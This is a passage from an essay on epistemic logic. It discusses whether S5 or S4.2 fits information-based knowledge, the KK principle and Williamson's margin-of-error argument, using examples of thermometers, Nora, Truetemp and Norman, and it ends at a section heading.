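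Now let p be "The line between us is up". The line is up, Alice sends "Hello", and Bob receives it. Bob now knows that the line is up. Alice doesn't, because she can't tell whether her message arrived. But she does know that if the line is up, Bob has received the message and knows it is up. She also knows that if the line is down, Bob doesn't know that it is down, because for all he can tell, she never sent anything. This state of knowledge could not arise when p was about rain. The earlier argument fails here because it relied on Bob's being able to tell Alice "I don't know p", and if the line were down, he couldn't tell her anything.

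Alice can get into the same state even if Bob has a separate, reliable line for replying to her, so that only her line to him can fail. If her line is down, she knows that she sent a message and Bob knows that he received none. They have enough information between them to conclude that the line is down, but neither can conclude it alone. Unlike the rain, the condition of the line affects what the two robots experience after the start, so it can leave each of them with a separate clue.

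Forgetting also makes the state possible, even when p is about rain. Suppose Alice knows that Bob never forgets that it is raining but may forget that it is dry. It is raining, and Bob knows it. He first tells her that he knows whether it is raining, and later that he doesn't know that it is dry. Alice can't tell whether it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is dry and Bob has forgotten. In general, an agent needs unlimited memory to remember every message it sends or receives, so a machine with finite memory can avoid forgetting only if the interaction is short enough.

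Fagin and colleagues prove that dropping any one of the three assumptions makes every state of knowledge consistent with S5 possible again, so no extra axiom is needed. They also describe distributed systems in which the "environment" is just the components' initial settings. If no component forgets, the components' pooled knowledge includes every fact about those settings. These systems require an extra axiom about pooled knowledge, but S5 remains complete for statements that mention only what individual components know.

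These results are consistent with every S5 axiom. They show that a designer who relies on S5 alone may plan for situations that can never occur, and that she can discover this only by considering how the system's parts store and exchange information.

### How every belief becomes knowledge

The more serious objection to S5 concerns agents that have beliefs and can be wrong. Take a voter who was certain that Hillary Clinton would win in 2016, and let Bp mean that she believes p. The following four principles all look plausible:

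- Negative introspection: ¬Kp → K¬Kp. If she does not know p, she knows that she does not.
- Consistency: Bp → ¬B¬p. She does not believe both p and its negation.
- Knowledge implies belief: Kp → Bp.
- Certainty: Bp → BKp. If she believes p, she believes that she knows p.

The certainty principle fits only a strong kind of belief. *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (Bjorndahl and Özgün, 2016) illustrates a weaker kind with "I believe Mary is in her office, but I'm not sure", which doesn't imply that the speaker believes she knows where Mary is. Someone who believes that nothing can travel faster than light may well have no such doubt, and the voter has none about Clinton.

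Suppose now that she believes p but does not know p. Then:

1. BKp, by certainty.
2. K¬Kp, by negative introspection.
3. B¬Kp, from line 2, because knowledge implies belief.
4. Lines 1 and 3 contradict consistency.

So nobody can believe p without knowing p. Knowledge also implies belief, so the two are equivalent. Since whatever anyone knows is true, nobody can have a false belief. The voter did not know that Clinton would win, because Clinton lost. By negative introspection, the voter knew, and therefore believed, that she did not know this, but she was also certain that she did know it.

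Halpern, who traces this argument to the philosopher Wolfgang Lenzen, describes three ways to avoid the conclusion without giving up consistency. The first is to reject S5. The second is to reject certainty, so that the voter may be sure of the result and still accept that she doesn't know it. Halpern is most sympathetic to this approach, mainly because it makes situations easy to model. The third, which he explores, is to restrict the principle that knowledge implies belief.

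In Halpern's model, Clinton wins in some of the situations compatible with the voter's information and loses in others. The voter gives probability 1 to a smaller set of these situations, in which Clinton always wins. For the voter to know something, it must be true throughout the larger set, and for her to believe it, it need only be true throughout the smaller one. To work out what she believes about her own knowledge, Halpern treats the smaller set as if it contained every possibility, since this is how things seem to her. She therefore believes that she knows Clinton will win. Judged by the larger set, she doesn't know it, and she knows that she doesn't, but she doesn't believe that she doesn't. Knowledge still implies belief about ordinary facts, such as who wins an election, but not about what she knows.

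It sounds odd to say that the voter knew something about herself that she firmly disbelieved. Halpern replies that the usual arguments that knowledge implies belief concern ordinary facts, and that it is unclear what would justify believing that one does not know something. This reply is stronger for information-based knowledge than for everyday knowledge. The voter's brain would have been in the same state whether Clinton won or lost, so in the information-based sense she knew that she didn't know who would win, just as the thermometer knows that it doesn't know the exact temperature. There was no reason for that information to influence her beliefs.

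The collapse is a good objection to S5 as an account of knowledge on the traditional analysis, which makes belief a condition of knowing. People who accept that analysis and think someone can be certain and wrong have to give up either certainty or negative introspection. The objection doesn't apply to S5 as an account of information-based knowledge, because such knowledge need not involve belief.

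### Stalnaker's logic of knowledge and belief

In *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, Stalnaker (2006) gives up negative introspection. He is interested in belief as subjective certainty, so he keeps the principle that someone who believes p also believes that she knows p. If p is false, she doesn't know it, and Stalnaker argues that she couldn't know that she doesn't know it without having inconsistent beliefs.

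His logic keeps axioms K, T and 4 for knowledge, although he accepts axiom 4 only provisionally. These three axioms make up the logic S4. He adds consistency, certainty, and the principle that knowledge implies belief, along with two principles about knowing one's own beliefs:

- Bp → KBp. If she believes p, she knows that she believes it.
- ¬Bp → K¬Bp. If she does not believe p, she knows that she does not.

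Klein, Roy and Gratzl (2018), in *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*, explain the difference between the two cases. Whether someone knows p depends partly on whether p is true, and she has no direct access to that. Her belief is a state of her own mind, and she is supposed to have privileged and immediate access to it. That access is a substantial assumption about minds, whereas the introspection axioms for thermometers follow from the definition. If Albert tacitly believed that Elizabeth died in 1603, he didn't know what he believed. But he isn't a counterexample to Stalnaker, because he was far from certain of the date.

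In this logic, belief turns out to be definable in terms of knowledge:

Bp ↔ ¬K¬Kp

A person believes p exactly when she does not know that she doesn't know p. Suppose she believes p. By certainty, she believes that she knows p. By consistency, she does not believe that she doesn't know p, and since knowledge implies belief, she does not know that she doesn't know p. Conversely, suppose she does not believe p. Then she knows that she doesn't believe it. It is a theorem that whoever does not believe p does not know p, so she also knows that she doesn't know p.

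Consistency now becomes a principle about knowledge alone. If we replace each B in Bp → ¬B¬p with ¬K¬K, we get:

¬K¬Kp → K¬K¬p

If, for all a person knows, she knows p, then she knows that she does not know that p is false. Adding this principle to S4 gives S4.2, a logic stronger than S4 but weaker than S5. *Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL* (Gamboa Guzman and Rozier, 2024) uses a proof assistant to check that S4.2 is sound and complete for relations between situations that meet three conditions. The relation must be reflexive and transitive, and whenever two situations are possible from a third, some situation must be possible from both of them. It does not have to be symmetric.

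Bjorndahl and Özgün think that Stalnaker's principles seem plausible together only because "know" changes its meaning between them. Sometimes a person knows p because her evidence guarantees it. A card player who holds three aces, for example, knows that her opponent does not hold two. In this sense, knowledge plausibly implies belief. But someone can be certain of p without being certain that her evidence guarantees it. She does seem to be certain that evidence guaranteeing p exists, whether or not she has it, and so to think that p is at least knowable.

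Bjorndahl and Özgün therefore use separate symbols for what a person knows and what is knowable. In the resulting logic, knowledge satisfies S5 and people can still have false beliefs. The voter may be certain that evidence somewhere guarantees Clinton's victory while admitting that she doesn't have it. They assume that a person is never mistaken about what evidence she has or what it entails. That is a strong assumption about a voter, but a thermometer's corresponding evidence is the number on its display, and it has no beliefs about that number to be mistaken about.

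### One fixed set of possibilities

The thermometer satisfies S5 only because the same set of possible situations applies whichever of them is actual. Suppose that it shows 20, and consider just three situations:

- Working: the display works and the room is at 22 degrees.
- Stuck and wrong: the display has stuck at 20 and the room is at 3 degrees.
- Stuck and right: the display has stuck at 20 and the room happens to be at 22 degrees.

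If the set of possible situations is fixed, all three are possible whichever is actual. The thermometer never knows that the room is at least 20 degrees, and it always knows that it doesn't know this. But an engineer might consider faults only when the display has stuck. In that case, when the display is working, "working" is the only possible situation, and the thermometer knows that the room is at least 20 degrees. When the display has stuck, all three situations are possible. The relation is no longer symmetric, because "working" is possible from "stuck and wrong", but "stuck and wrong" is not possible from "working".

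Negative introspection now fails. When the display has stuck and the room is at 3 degrees, the thermometer doesn't know that the room is at least 20 degrees, since that is false. But it doesn't know that it doesn't know this, because the situation in which it is working is still possible, and in that situation it does know. By Stalnaker's definition, it falsely *believes* that the room is at least 20 degrees, which is how McCarthy would have liked to describe it. If the display has stuck but the room happens to be at 22 degrees, the thermometer has a true belief that isn't knowledge, rather like Smith's belief about the man with ten coins. Klein, Roy and Gratzl use a similar model with three situations to prove that true belief and knowledge differ in Stalnaker's logic.

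Schwarz argues that human knowledge follows the same pattern. We know that we have hands, so what we know rules out our being handless brains in vats with the same experiences. A brain in a vat knows much less, and nothing it knows rules out its being an ordinary person with hands. The ordinary situation is therefore possible given what the brain in a vat knows, but not the reverse. Anyone who insists on a fixed set of possibilities that includes both situations must conclude that none of us knows we have hands.

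Whether S5 or S4.2 is the right logic for a thermometer depends on what the person describing it means by "know". Examining the thermometer would not settle the question, because its mechanism is the same on either approach. If "know" means that the present state guarantees the fact, given one fixed model of what is possible, S5 is right, and Fagin and colleagues have good reason to call its axioms uncontroversial for this notion. An engineer who wants to describe a thermometer as wrong about the temperature, or as unaware that it doesn't know, has to let the possibilities vary or represent its beliefs separately.

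## Does knowing require knowing that one knows?

S5 and S4.2 differ on negative introspection, but both include the KK principle, which says that whoever knows p knows that they know p. For a thermometer, this follows from the definition of information-based knowledge. It is much less clear that the principle holds for people, who can learn something in a good way without being able to tell that the way was good.

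### Two claims and a regress

People often confuse two claims about second-order knowledge. The KK principle is that anyone who knows p also knows that she knows it. The second claim, which we can call the ingredient claim, is that second-order knowledge is part of what makes something knowledge, so that a person knows p partly because she knows that she knows it.

The KK principle says that anything that knows something also knows that it knows it. The ingredient claim says that this second piece of knowledge is part of what makes the first one knowledge. The ingredient claim implies the KK principle, since nothing can exist without its ingredients, but the KK principle doesn't imply the ingredient claim. For example, a thermometer that shows 20 knows that the room is at least 20 degrees because of the way its display depends on the temperature. It also knows that it knows this, but this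 further knowledge is a by-product of the same dependence and contributes nothing to the original knowledge.

The ingredient claim leads to a regress. Suppose Susan knows that Alyssa is a musician. Then, on this claim:

1. Susan knows it partly because she knows that she knows it.
2. Her second-order knowledge is knowledge too, so she has it partly because she knows that she knows that she knows it.
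3. This third level depends in turn on a fourth, the fourth on a fifth, and so on without end.

The KK principle also gives Susan infinitely many levels of knowledge, but that series has a starting point. If Alyssa is a musician, then it is true that she is a musician, true that this is true, and so on forever. Nobody objects to this series, because each truth depends on the one before it and the first depends on Alyssa being a musician. The KK principle likewise allows all of Susan's higher levels of knowledge to depend on her knowing that Alyssa is a musician. On the ingredient claim, each level depends on the level above it, so no level can come first.

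A defender could accept the endless chain of dependence, but would still have to explain how Susan comes to have all the knowledge in the chain when someone who merely guesses has none of it. It doesn't help to say that knowing p and knowing that one knows p are the same state, because Susan's knowledge would then depend on itself.

Distinguishing two grades of knowledge is more promising. Susan might have the higher grade if she knows p in an ordinary way and also knows, in the same way, that she knows it. The regress then stops after one step, but only because ordinary knowledge doesn't require second-order knowledge. In a related proposal from 1967, mentioned in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman required a person with inferential knowledge to correctly reconstruct the important links in the causal chain from the fact to her belief. There is no regress if the reconstruction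 only has to be correct, but if it has to be inferential knowledge, she must also reconstruct the causes of her reconstruction, and so on.

### Hintikka's strong sense of knowing

The regress is no objection to the KK principle itself, which the logician Jaakko Hintikka defended in 1962 in one of the first modal logics of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument using a clarification he published in 1970. The argument applies only when someone knows p from conclusive evidence, meaning that no further inquiry could give her a reason to stop believing p. Suppose her evidence leaves open the possibility that she does not know p. Then further inquiry could in principle reveal that she does not know it, which would give her a reason to stop believing p, since people should not believe what they do not know. So her evidence would not be conclusive. Conclusive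 evidence for p must therefore also rule out her not knowing p.

One may doubt that people should believe only what they know. Many of us believe that a friend will arrive on time without claiming to know it. A more important limit, which Hintikka himself stressed, is that the argument concerns a very strong, idealised sense of "know". He did not think people use the word this way in everyday speech, so he could agree that a dog or a small child knows things in the everyday sense without knowing that it knows them.

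Hintikka did not recommend the strong sense. He thought that many philosophers had used it, and he wanted to show them what it committed them to. He thought its standards were unrealistically high. Following Karl Popper, he also held that philosophers and scientists should keep inquiring, whereas conclusive evidence would make further inquiry pointless. His argument therefore gives little support to the KK principle for the knowledge that people ordinarily ascribe to one another.

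### Reliable belief without self-knowledge

Goldman and others later proposed that knowledge is, roughly, true belief that comes from a reliable process. This is an externalist view, because nobody can tell by reflection alone whether a process is reliable. Take a dog that recognises its owner's footsteps and is hardly ever wrong. On this view, the dog knows that its owner is at the door. But it has no idea that its hearing is reliable and lacks the concept of knowledge, so it does not know that it knows. Internalists deny that reliability is enough for knowledge, and point to imaginary people whose accurate beliefs come from a device they know nothing about.

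Defenders of the KK principle usually respond to the dog by weakening the principle. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, defend the view that whoever knows p is in a position to know that she knows it, but allow three kinds of exception. The knower may lack a concept she needs, such as the concept of knowledge or of herself. She may be unable to reason from what she knows, like someone who can dial a friend's number but cannot recall it in any other way. Or being asked whether she knows may unsettle her, like someone who remembers that Germany won the 2014 World Cup but starts to wonder how good her memory is when asked whether she knows this.

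Das and Salow point out that the same cases are exceptions to a principle few people want to give up, that whoever knows something is in a position to know its obvious consequences. The person who can only dial the number is in no position to know that it contains two sixes. So these cases are not a special problem for the KK principle. They show that both principles must be restricted to people who can use the fact as a premise in their reasoning.

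However, even someone who has every relevant concept and reasons well may know nothing about the reliability of the process behind her belief. An externalist would naturally say that she can know p without being in a position to know that she does, but whether this follows depends on what second-order knowledge requires. If it too requires only the right relation to the facts, she may have it without ever having examined the process, just as the thermometer does.

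### A margin of two degrees

Timothy Williamson's argument against the KK principle, from his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), applies even to people who have the concept of knowledge, reason perfectly, and are limited only by inexact perception. His examples include judging the height of a distant tree and the number of people in a crowd, but the argument also works for judging temperature.

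Nora walks into a 20-degree room and judges its temperature by feel. Suppose that temperatures are whole numbers of degrees, and that a temperature is possible for Nora if it is within 2 degrees of the true one. As with the thermometer, she knows something if and only if it is true in every situation possible for her.

1. The possible temperatures are 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, so Nora knows that the room is at least 18 degrees.
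2. If the room were at 18 degrees, the possible temperatures would be 16 to 20, so she would not know that it was at least 18.
3. At 20 degrees, 18 is possible for her. So, for all she knows, she does not know that the room is at least 18.
4. She therefore knows that the room is at least 18 degrees, but she does not know that she knows it.

She does know that she knows something weaker, namely that the room is at least 16 degrees. In general, if the true temperature is t, Nora has n levels of knowledge that the room is at least x degrees if and only if

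t − 2n ≥ x

Each extra level costs her 2 degrees. When the room is at 20, the results are:

| Level | Highest x for which she has it |
|---|---|
| She knows that the room is at least x | 18 |
| She knows that she knows it | 16 |
| She knows that she knows that she knows it | 14 |
| Ten levels | 0 |

Williamson also argues against the KK principle from a principle about inexact knowledge, so his case does not rest only on a definition of "possible" that someone might say was chosen to make KK fail. For Nora, the principle about inexact knowledge is that if she knows the room is not at n degrees, its true temperature is not within 2 degrees of n. The usual reason for accepting this is that knowledge must be safe, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. If the room is at 20 and Nora believes that it is not at 19, she could easily have believed the same thing in a room at 19,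 where it would have been false.

Suppose Nora has thought about the limits of her senses and knows this margin principle. San (2023), in *KK, Knowledge, Knowability*, derives a contradiction from such assumptions for a tree 100 inches tall. With Nora's margin, the derivation is shorter:

1. The room is at 20 degrees, and Nora knows that it is not at 17.
2. By the KK principle, she knows that she knows this.
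3. She also knows the margin principle, so she can infer that the temperature is not within 2 degrees of 17. In particular, she knows that the room is not at 19.
4. But by the margin principle, she cannot know this, because 19 is within 2 degrees of the true temperature.

One of the assumptions must be rejected. Williamson rejects the KK principle, while others reject the margin principle. Mahtani (2008) argues in *Williamson on inexact knowledge* that Williamson's case for such principles fails when the quantity could not easily have had a different value. For example, if a very dependable heating system keeps the room at exactly 20 degrees, Nora may be in no danger of falsely believing that it is not at 19. This limits the margin principle's scope, but a counterexample to the KK principle needs only one ordinary room whose temperature could easily have been different.

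Safety is also open to dispute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example by Neta and Rohrbaugh in which someone drinks pure water beside a person who has just won the lottery. If the lottery winner had lost, she would have put a tasteless poison in the glass. The drinker seems to know that the water is pure, though he could easily have been wrong. Even so, the margin principle remains plausible for Nora. If she can't feel any difference between 19 and 20 degrees, it is hard to see how she could know by feeling the air that the room is not at 19.

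Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, replies that margin principles describe only what a person knows from one inexact observation. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, likewise hold that knowledge gained by reflection need not leave a margin for error. On this approach, Nora could know by reasoning, though not by feel, that the room is not at 19, and the contradiction disappears.

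But if Nora also knew exactly which temperatures her senses rule out, she could work out the exact temperature. Her senses rule out 17 and everything below it, and 23 and everything above it. Since her margin is 2 degrees, the room must be at 20. It seems incredible that anyone could turn a rough impression into an exact measurement this way. A defender can reply that nobody knows her own margin so precisely, but even if Nora knew only that it was at least 1 degree, she could improve "at least 18" to "at least 19" just by thinking about what she already knew.

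### What decides between the two models

In Nora's case, 18 is possible when the room is at 20, and 16 is possible when it is at 18, but 16 is not possible when it is at 20. The relation is not transitive because differences too small for her to notice add up to one she can notice easily. Williamson proves in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* that the KK principle holds exactly when the relation between situations is transitive. Sameness of local state is always transitive, so the thermometer satisfies the principle.

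The thermometer that rounds down to a multiple of 5 has sharp boundaries. It shows 20 at both 20 and 24 degrees but 25 at 25 degrees, even though 24 is much closer to 25 than to 20. Nora's sense of temperature has no such boundaries, so if she finds it hard to tell 22 from 23, she finds it about as hard to tell 24 from 25.

Williamson uses a clock with one hand and no marks on its face to examine whether someone like Nora can still be described by her local state. An observer sees the clock from some distance and can tell roughly, but not exactly, where the hand points, and she is equally good at this all round the dial. Suppose she is in the same internal state when the hand points to either of two positions one minute apart. Because she is equally good everywhere, she is also in the same state for the next two positions, and the two after that. Sameness is transitive, so she must be in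 the same state wherever the hand points, and looking at the clock teaches her nothing. Otherwise, every change in the hand's position, however small, must put her into a different state.

If so, her state carries exact information about the hand, and in the information-based sense she knows exactly where it points. Yet she can say only roughly where it points. Williamson compares this with blood pressure. The total state of someone's body carries exact information about her blood pressure, but she has to measure it to find out what it is.

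A coarser local state avoids this result for Nora. Suppose her state records only how warm the room feels to her, and that this is never off by more than 2 degrees. If the room feels like 20 degrees, it is between 18 and 22, so she knows that it is at least 18. If it were at 18 and still felt like 20, she would be in the same local state, so she would still know that it is at least 18. The KK principle holds again, because the range of possible temperatures is now centred on how warm the room feels rather than on its actual temperature.

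This is a good model of an instrument with a guaranteed tolerance. It is less convincing for Nora, because she probably can't tell the feeling of 20 degrees from that of 21. Williamson argues in his book that people are not always in a position to know even how they feel. Imagine someone who feels freezing at dawn, warms up slowly and feels hot by noon, without noticing any change from one millisecond to the next. Suppose that whenever she feels cold, she knows it. Her knowledge would not be safe if she stopped feeling cold a millisecond later, so she must still feel cold then. If we repeated this step for every millisecond of the morning, we would have to conclude that she feels cold at noon.

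Which model applies therefore depends on whether knowing requires only being in a state or also judging what that state indicates. An engineer who asks what information a display carries needs only the state, and the KK principle follows. When we ask what Nora knows in the everyday sense, we usually mean what she can reliably judge, and her judgements have a margin of error. Her body can carry information about the exact temperature even though she knows only that it is at least 18 degrees.

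### Knowledge under normal conditions

Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco defend the KK principle for a kind of knowledge that also requires belief. As Williamson presents their account, Nora's state carries the information that the room is at least 18 degrees if the room is always at least that warm when conditions are normal and she is in that state. She knows that the room is at least 18 degrees if conditions are in fact normal and she believes it because of her state. The account is externalist because she doesn't need to check that conditions are normal.

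The KK principle follows much as it did for the thermometer. The connection between Nora's state and the temperature holds in every normal situation, not just the actual one. So whenever she is in that state and conditions are normal, she is in a position to know that the room is at least 18. Her state therefore also carries the information that she is in this position. When conditions are abnormal, she knows nothing, so she has no knowledge to be unaware of. But she may not know that she knows nothing, so negative introspection can fail, as it did when an engineer considered faults only for a display that had stuck.

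Williamson objects that what is normal can change. When women's voting had only just become normal, for example, the fact that it was normal was still a novelty, and so not itself normal. So something can normally be the case without it normally being the case that it is normally so, and the defence depends on an inference from the first to the second. Stalnaker and Greco could rescue the inference by using one fixed set of normal conditions for every situation. But they would still face Williamson's objection about the clock, since the observer would automatically count as being in a position to know her exact state.

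In *Could KK Be OK?* (2014), Greco adds that the principle holds within any one context but can fail if the context changes partway through. Suppose someone asks Nora whether the room is at least 18 degrees, and she says yes. If then asked whether she knows that she knows this, she may start to think about how her senses could mislead her. Under the stricter standard that then applies, she doesn't know that she knows, but she also doesn't know that the room is at least 18 degrees. This may well explain why people hesitate over such questions, but it does not answer the margin argument, because the standard there stays at 2 degrees throughout.

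### From "it is raining" to "I know that it is raining"

Das and Salow begin with how people find out what they know. Someone packing for a holiday may wonder whether to take her address book. She recalls where each of her friends lives and concludes that she knows all the addresses, so she answers a question about her own knowledge by thinking about her friends' homes. Her inference has the form "p, so I know that p". Whenever she knows the premise, the conclusion must be true.

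The margin argument suggests that the conclusion may still fall short of knowledge, because it could easily have been false. At 20 degrees, Nora knows that the room is at least 18 and infers that she knows it. But the room could easily have been at 19, and then she would not have known that it was at least 18. She might still have had the same true belief and drawn the same inference, and her conclusion would have been false.

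Das and Salow answer that only beliefs with the same basis matter. At 20 degrees, Nora's basis is an inference from something she knows. At 19 it would have been an inference from something she merely believes, so that mistake is irrelevant. They support this distinction with an example about deduction. A woman sees a sheep in a field and infers that there is a sheep or a cow there. The sheep had nearly escaped a moment earlier. If it had escaped, someone would have kept her from looking and told her falsely that there was a sheep in the field, and she would have drawn the same conclusion. Nobody thinks this possibility spoils her actual knowledge, so they argue that the basis of her conclusion can't just be an inference from something she believes.

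We could instead say that the woman's basis is an inference from something she believes *because she saw it*. This would exclude the false testimony and leave her knowledge intact, but it would not help Nora, who would be relying on her sense of temperature at 19 degrees as well as at 20. Das and Salow reject the proposal because it includes too much detail to be a good explanation of why the woman's conclusion is true. She would have been right however she had come to know about the sheep. Their objection is a weak reason to ignore the similarity between Nora's situations at 19 and at 20, which differ by one degree that she can't feel. Williamson adds that having the same basis is transitive, whereas being formed in a similar way is not, so Das and Salow introduce transitivity by choosing to speak of bases.

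### People who deny the KK principle

*KK is Wrong Because We Say So* (Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2024) gives a counterexample to the KK principle, which holds that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Say that someone "100-knows" a thing if they have a hundred levels of knowledge of it, meaning that they know it, know that they know it, and so on. Dudley says that he knows he has hands but doesn't 100-know it. He says only what he believes, and he never believes what he knows to be false. If the KK principle is true and Dudley knows he has hands, then he 100-knows it and knows that he does, so he would not believe, or say, that he doesn't. But he does say this, so if he knows he has hands, the principle is false.

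A defender of the KK principle can insist that Dudley does not know he has hands. But this implies that hardly anyone who disagrees with the principle in this way knows anything, a position that Goldstein and Hawthorne call "radically combative". They also describe Agnes, who has no opinion about whether she 100-knows that she has hands, because she is unsure what knowledge is. Similarly, she can't say whether she loves Boris, whom she wishes well but finds tiresome, because she is unsure whether loving someone requires enjoying their company. Agnes doesn't know what the conditions for knowledge are, whereas the usual externalist objection involves someone who cannot tell whether she meets one of them, such as reliability.

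Perhaps people like Dudley have one set of beliefs for philosophy classes and another for ordinary life, and the KK principle holds within each set. Goldstein and Hawthorne reply with the example of Tim, who points to his hands during a class and cites the fact that he has them as something he knows but doesn't 100-know. If the KK principle holds for Tim's classroom beliefs, then by the standards of the classroom he doesn't know that he has hands, or anything else about the world around him. This is a strong objection to the KK principle for ordinary knowledge, but it doesn't affect information-based knowledge, because someone can firmly disbelieve what he knows in that sense. Dudley might 100-know that he has hands and sincerely deny it, as Albert would deny knowing when Queen Elizabeth died.

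### Weakened versions

Despite these objections, the KK principle would explain why it sounds very odd to say "It is raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is." If people should assert only what they know, the principle implies that nobody should assert this sentence, because nobody could know both halves of it. Hewson and Kirkpatrick, in *Indicative Conditionals and Epistemic Luminosity*, discuss Kevin Dorst's related point that, given some natural principles about conditionals, people who reject the KK principle must sometimes accept sentences like "If I don't know that it's raining, then it's raining."

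The KK principle might also help explain how people coordinate. San describes a team whose members must each enter the same code to disarm a bomb, which will explode if only some of them do. If headquarters sends the code on an open channel, everyone enters it. If it sends the code to each member privately, each may think that nobody else has it, and do nothing. Everyone knows the code in both cases, but only in the first does everyone know that everyone knows it, and so on. Greco argues that people can reach so many levels of shared knowledge because having one level already gives them the next. If each extra level required something more, as it requires another 2 degrees for Nora, the team could reach only a few.

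San proves that two modest principles together imply both the KK principle and full negative introspection. The first is that whoever knows p *could* know that they know it, which may seem to be all that the considerations above need. One might accept it because most failures of the KK principle come from limits that a person might not have had, such as poor eyesight or a missing concept. The second, which one might accept for the same reason, is that whoever does not know p could know that they do not.

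To follow the proof, write ◇ for "it is possible that", and Mp for "for all she knows, p", which is short for ¬K¬p. The two weak principles are

Kp → ◇KKp and ¬Kp → ◇K¬Kp

Suppose, for contradiction, that p is true but KKMp is false, and let q stand for this whole supposition, p ∧ ¬KKMp.

1. Mq, because nobody can know that a truth is false.
2. ◇KMq, from line 1 by the weak principle about ignorance.
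3. ◇◇◇KKKMq, from line 2 by using the weak KK principle twice.
4. KKKMq implies KKKMp, because q includes p. It also implies ¬KKKMp, because q includes ¬KKMp. So line 3 says that a contradiction is possible.

Therefore p → KKMp holds for every p. Substituting Kp for p gives Kp → KKMKp. The same result implies MKp → p, so we can replace MKp with p and obtain Kp → KKp, which is the KK principle. Negative introspection then follows.

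Nearly all philosophers reject full negative introspection for human knowledge, and anyone who does so must therefore reject at least one of the weak principles. This also casts doubt on the arguments from odd assertions and from coordination, since San shows that similar arguments would support the weak principle about ignorance. For example, a team can also coordinate on the fact that nobody knows the code.

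The weak KK principle on its own does not imply the full one, but it conflicts with a stronger version of the margin argument. Suppose someone looking at a tree knows that it is more than an inch tall and that, for all she knows, it is 100 inches tall. Suppose she also knows the margin principle for heights, knows that she knows it, and so on for enough levels. Then she can work out that she does not 100-know that the tree isn't an inch tall. So she knows a conjunction, that the tree isn't an inch tall and that she doesn't 100-know this. Repeated use of the weak KK principle implies that she could 100-know this conjunction. But then she would 100-know that the tree isn't an inch tall, so the conjunction she knew would be false. A defender of the weak principle can avoid this contradiction by denying that anyone knows the margin principle at so many levels.

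## Must a knower be able to see its own reasons?

Most people recognise a friend's face at once, but few could list the features they recognise it by. They seem to know who it is without being able to give their grounds. Being unable to give one's grounds is different from failing to know that one knows, which the KK principle rules out. When Albert gets his quiz paper back, he learns that he knew the date of Elizabeth's death, but he may still have no idea where he learned it. Conversely, a pupil who has just proved a theorem can state her reasons in full without ever having asked herself whether she knows it.

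Internalists think a knower must be able to work out, by reflecting, what supports her belief. Externalists think facts about her and her surroundings can support it even if she has never considered them.

### Beliefs as thermometer readings

If all knowledge rested on reasons that the knower also knew, each reason would need a further reason, without end. The philosopher David Armstrong concluded that people must know some things without inferring them from anything else. In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), he compared such knowledge to the reading of a good thermometer, which is right because laws of nature connect it with the temperature. Mattey explains in *Externalism and the Truth Connection* (2002) that Armstrong required a law-like connection between a person's belief that p and the fact that p, such that if she believes p, p must be true.

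Armstrong argued that the connection is necessary because without it, someone with a true belief might just be lucky. He argued that it is also sufficient because it is hard to find anything else that knowledge without inference requires. His condition resembles the information-based definition, with a belief in place of the local state. For example, Susan looks out of the window and knows that it is raining if, in her circumstances, she would not believe it unless it were raining. She doesn't need to know anything about eyes or light.

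Alvin Goldman's reliabilism asks for less than a law. In the simplest version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* sets out, a person S knows that p if and only if

1. S believes p,
2. p is true, and
3. a reliable process produced S's belief that p.

A process is reliable if it produces mostly true beliefs. Goldman also required that the process would do the same, or at least avoid producing false beliefs, in relevant situations that didn't arise.

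It is hard to say which process produced a given belief. Susan's belief about the rain came from eyesight, but also from eyesight in good light, and from looking through that particular window on a Tuesday. These processes may differ in how often they lead to the truth. This is known as the generality problem, and Mattey describes it as a choice between two errors. A process described too broadly may include many cases in which people go wrong. But if we describe it as whatever happens in just the cases where we already think the person knows, the theory no longer explains anything.

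In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Goldman aims to explain the standards people ordinarily use to call beliefs justified, not to recommend better ones. Ordinary judgements about particular cases therefore count as evidence for or against his theory, which makes it easier to test. His critics described imaginary people whose beliefs are reliable but don't seem to be knowledge.

### Truetemp and Norman

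In Keith Lehrer's thought experiment, a surgeon operates on Mr Truetemp's brain and, without telling him, implants a tiny device called a "tempucomp". The device accurately measures the temperature through a tip on his scalp, which he doesn't notice, and then causes him to think of that temperature. It also makes him accept these thoughts without reflection. Truetemp is slightly puzzled about why he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer. One day he correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees.

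Lehrer asks whether Truetemp knows this and answers "Surely not". In his view, Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know that it is correct. Lehrer grants that people sometimes call merely having correct information "knowledge", even when it came from a lucky guess, but he is interested in a more demanding kind of knowledge.

If Lehrer meant that knowing p always requires knowing that one's thought that p is correct, his view would face a regress much like the one that defeated the ingredient claim. It is more charitable to read him as saying that Truetemp has no *reason* to trust his thoughts about the temperature.

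Laurence BonJour presented a similar case in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980). Norman is a clairvoyant who is completely reliable on certain subjects, under conditions that usually hold. He has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. One day his power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has no other evidence for or against this.

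BonJour considers two ways of filling in the story. In one, Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, and his belief that the President is in New York depends on this. But he has no grounds for thinking that he is clairvoyant, so BonJour regards both beliefs as irrational. In the other, Norman has no opinion about clairvoyance, so as far as he can tell, he couldn't have found out where the President is. BonJour asks why he doesn't dismiss the belief as a hunch, and calls him "epistemically irrational and irresponsible" for keeping it.

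Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, points out that BonJour's criticism is about what Norman does when he reflects. He should plausibly be suspicious if he asks himself how he could know where the President is. But he may never ask, and people seldom ask this about things they see or remember. An internalist can reply that a belief is justified only if the believer *would* find good grounds for it on reflection. Norman's belief fails this condition, but the story was meant to support the condition. It does so only if we judge that Norman doesn't know where the President is even before he starts to wonder.

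### What the stories may be testing

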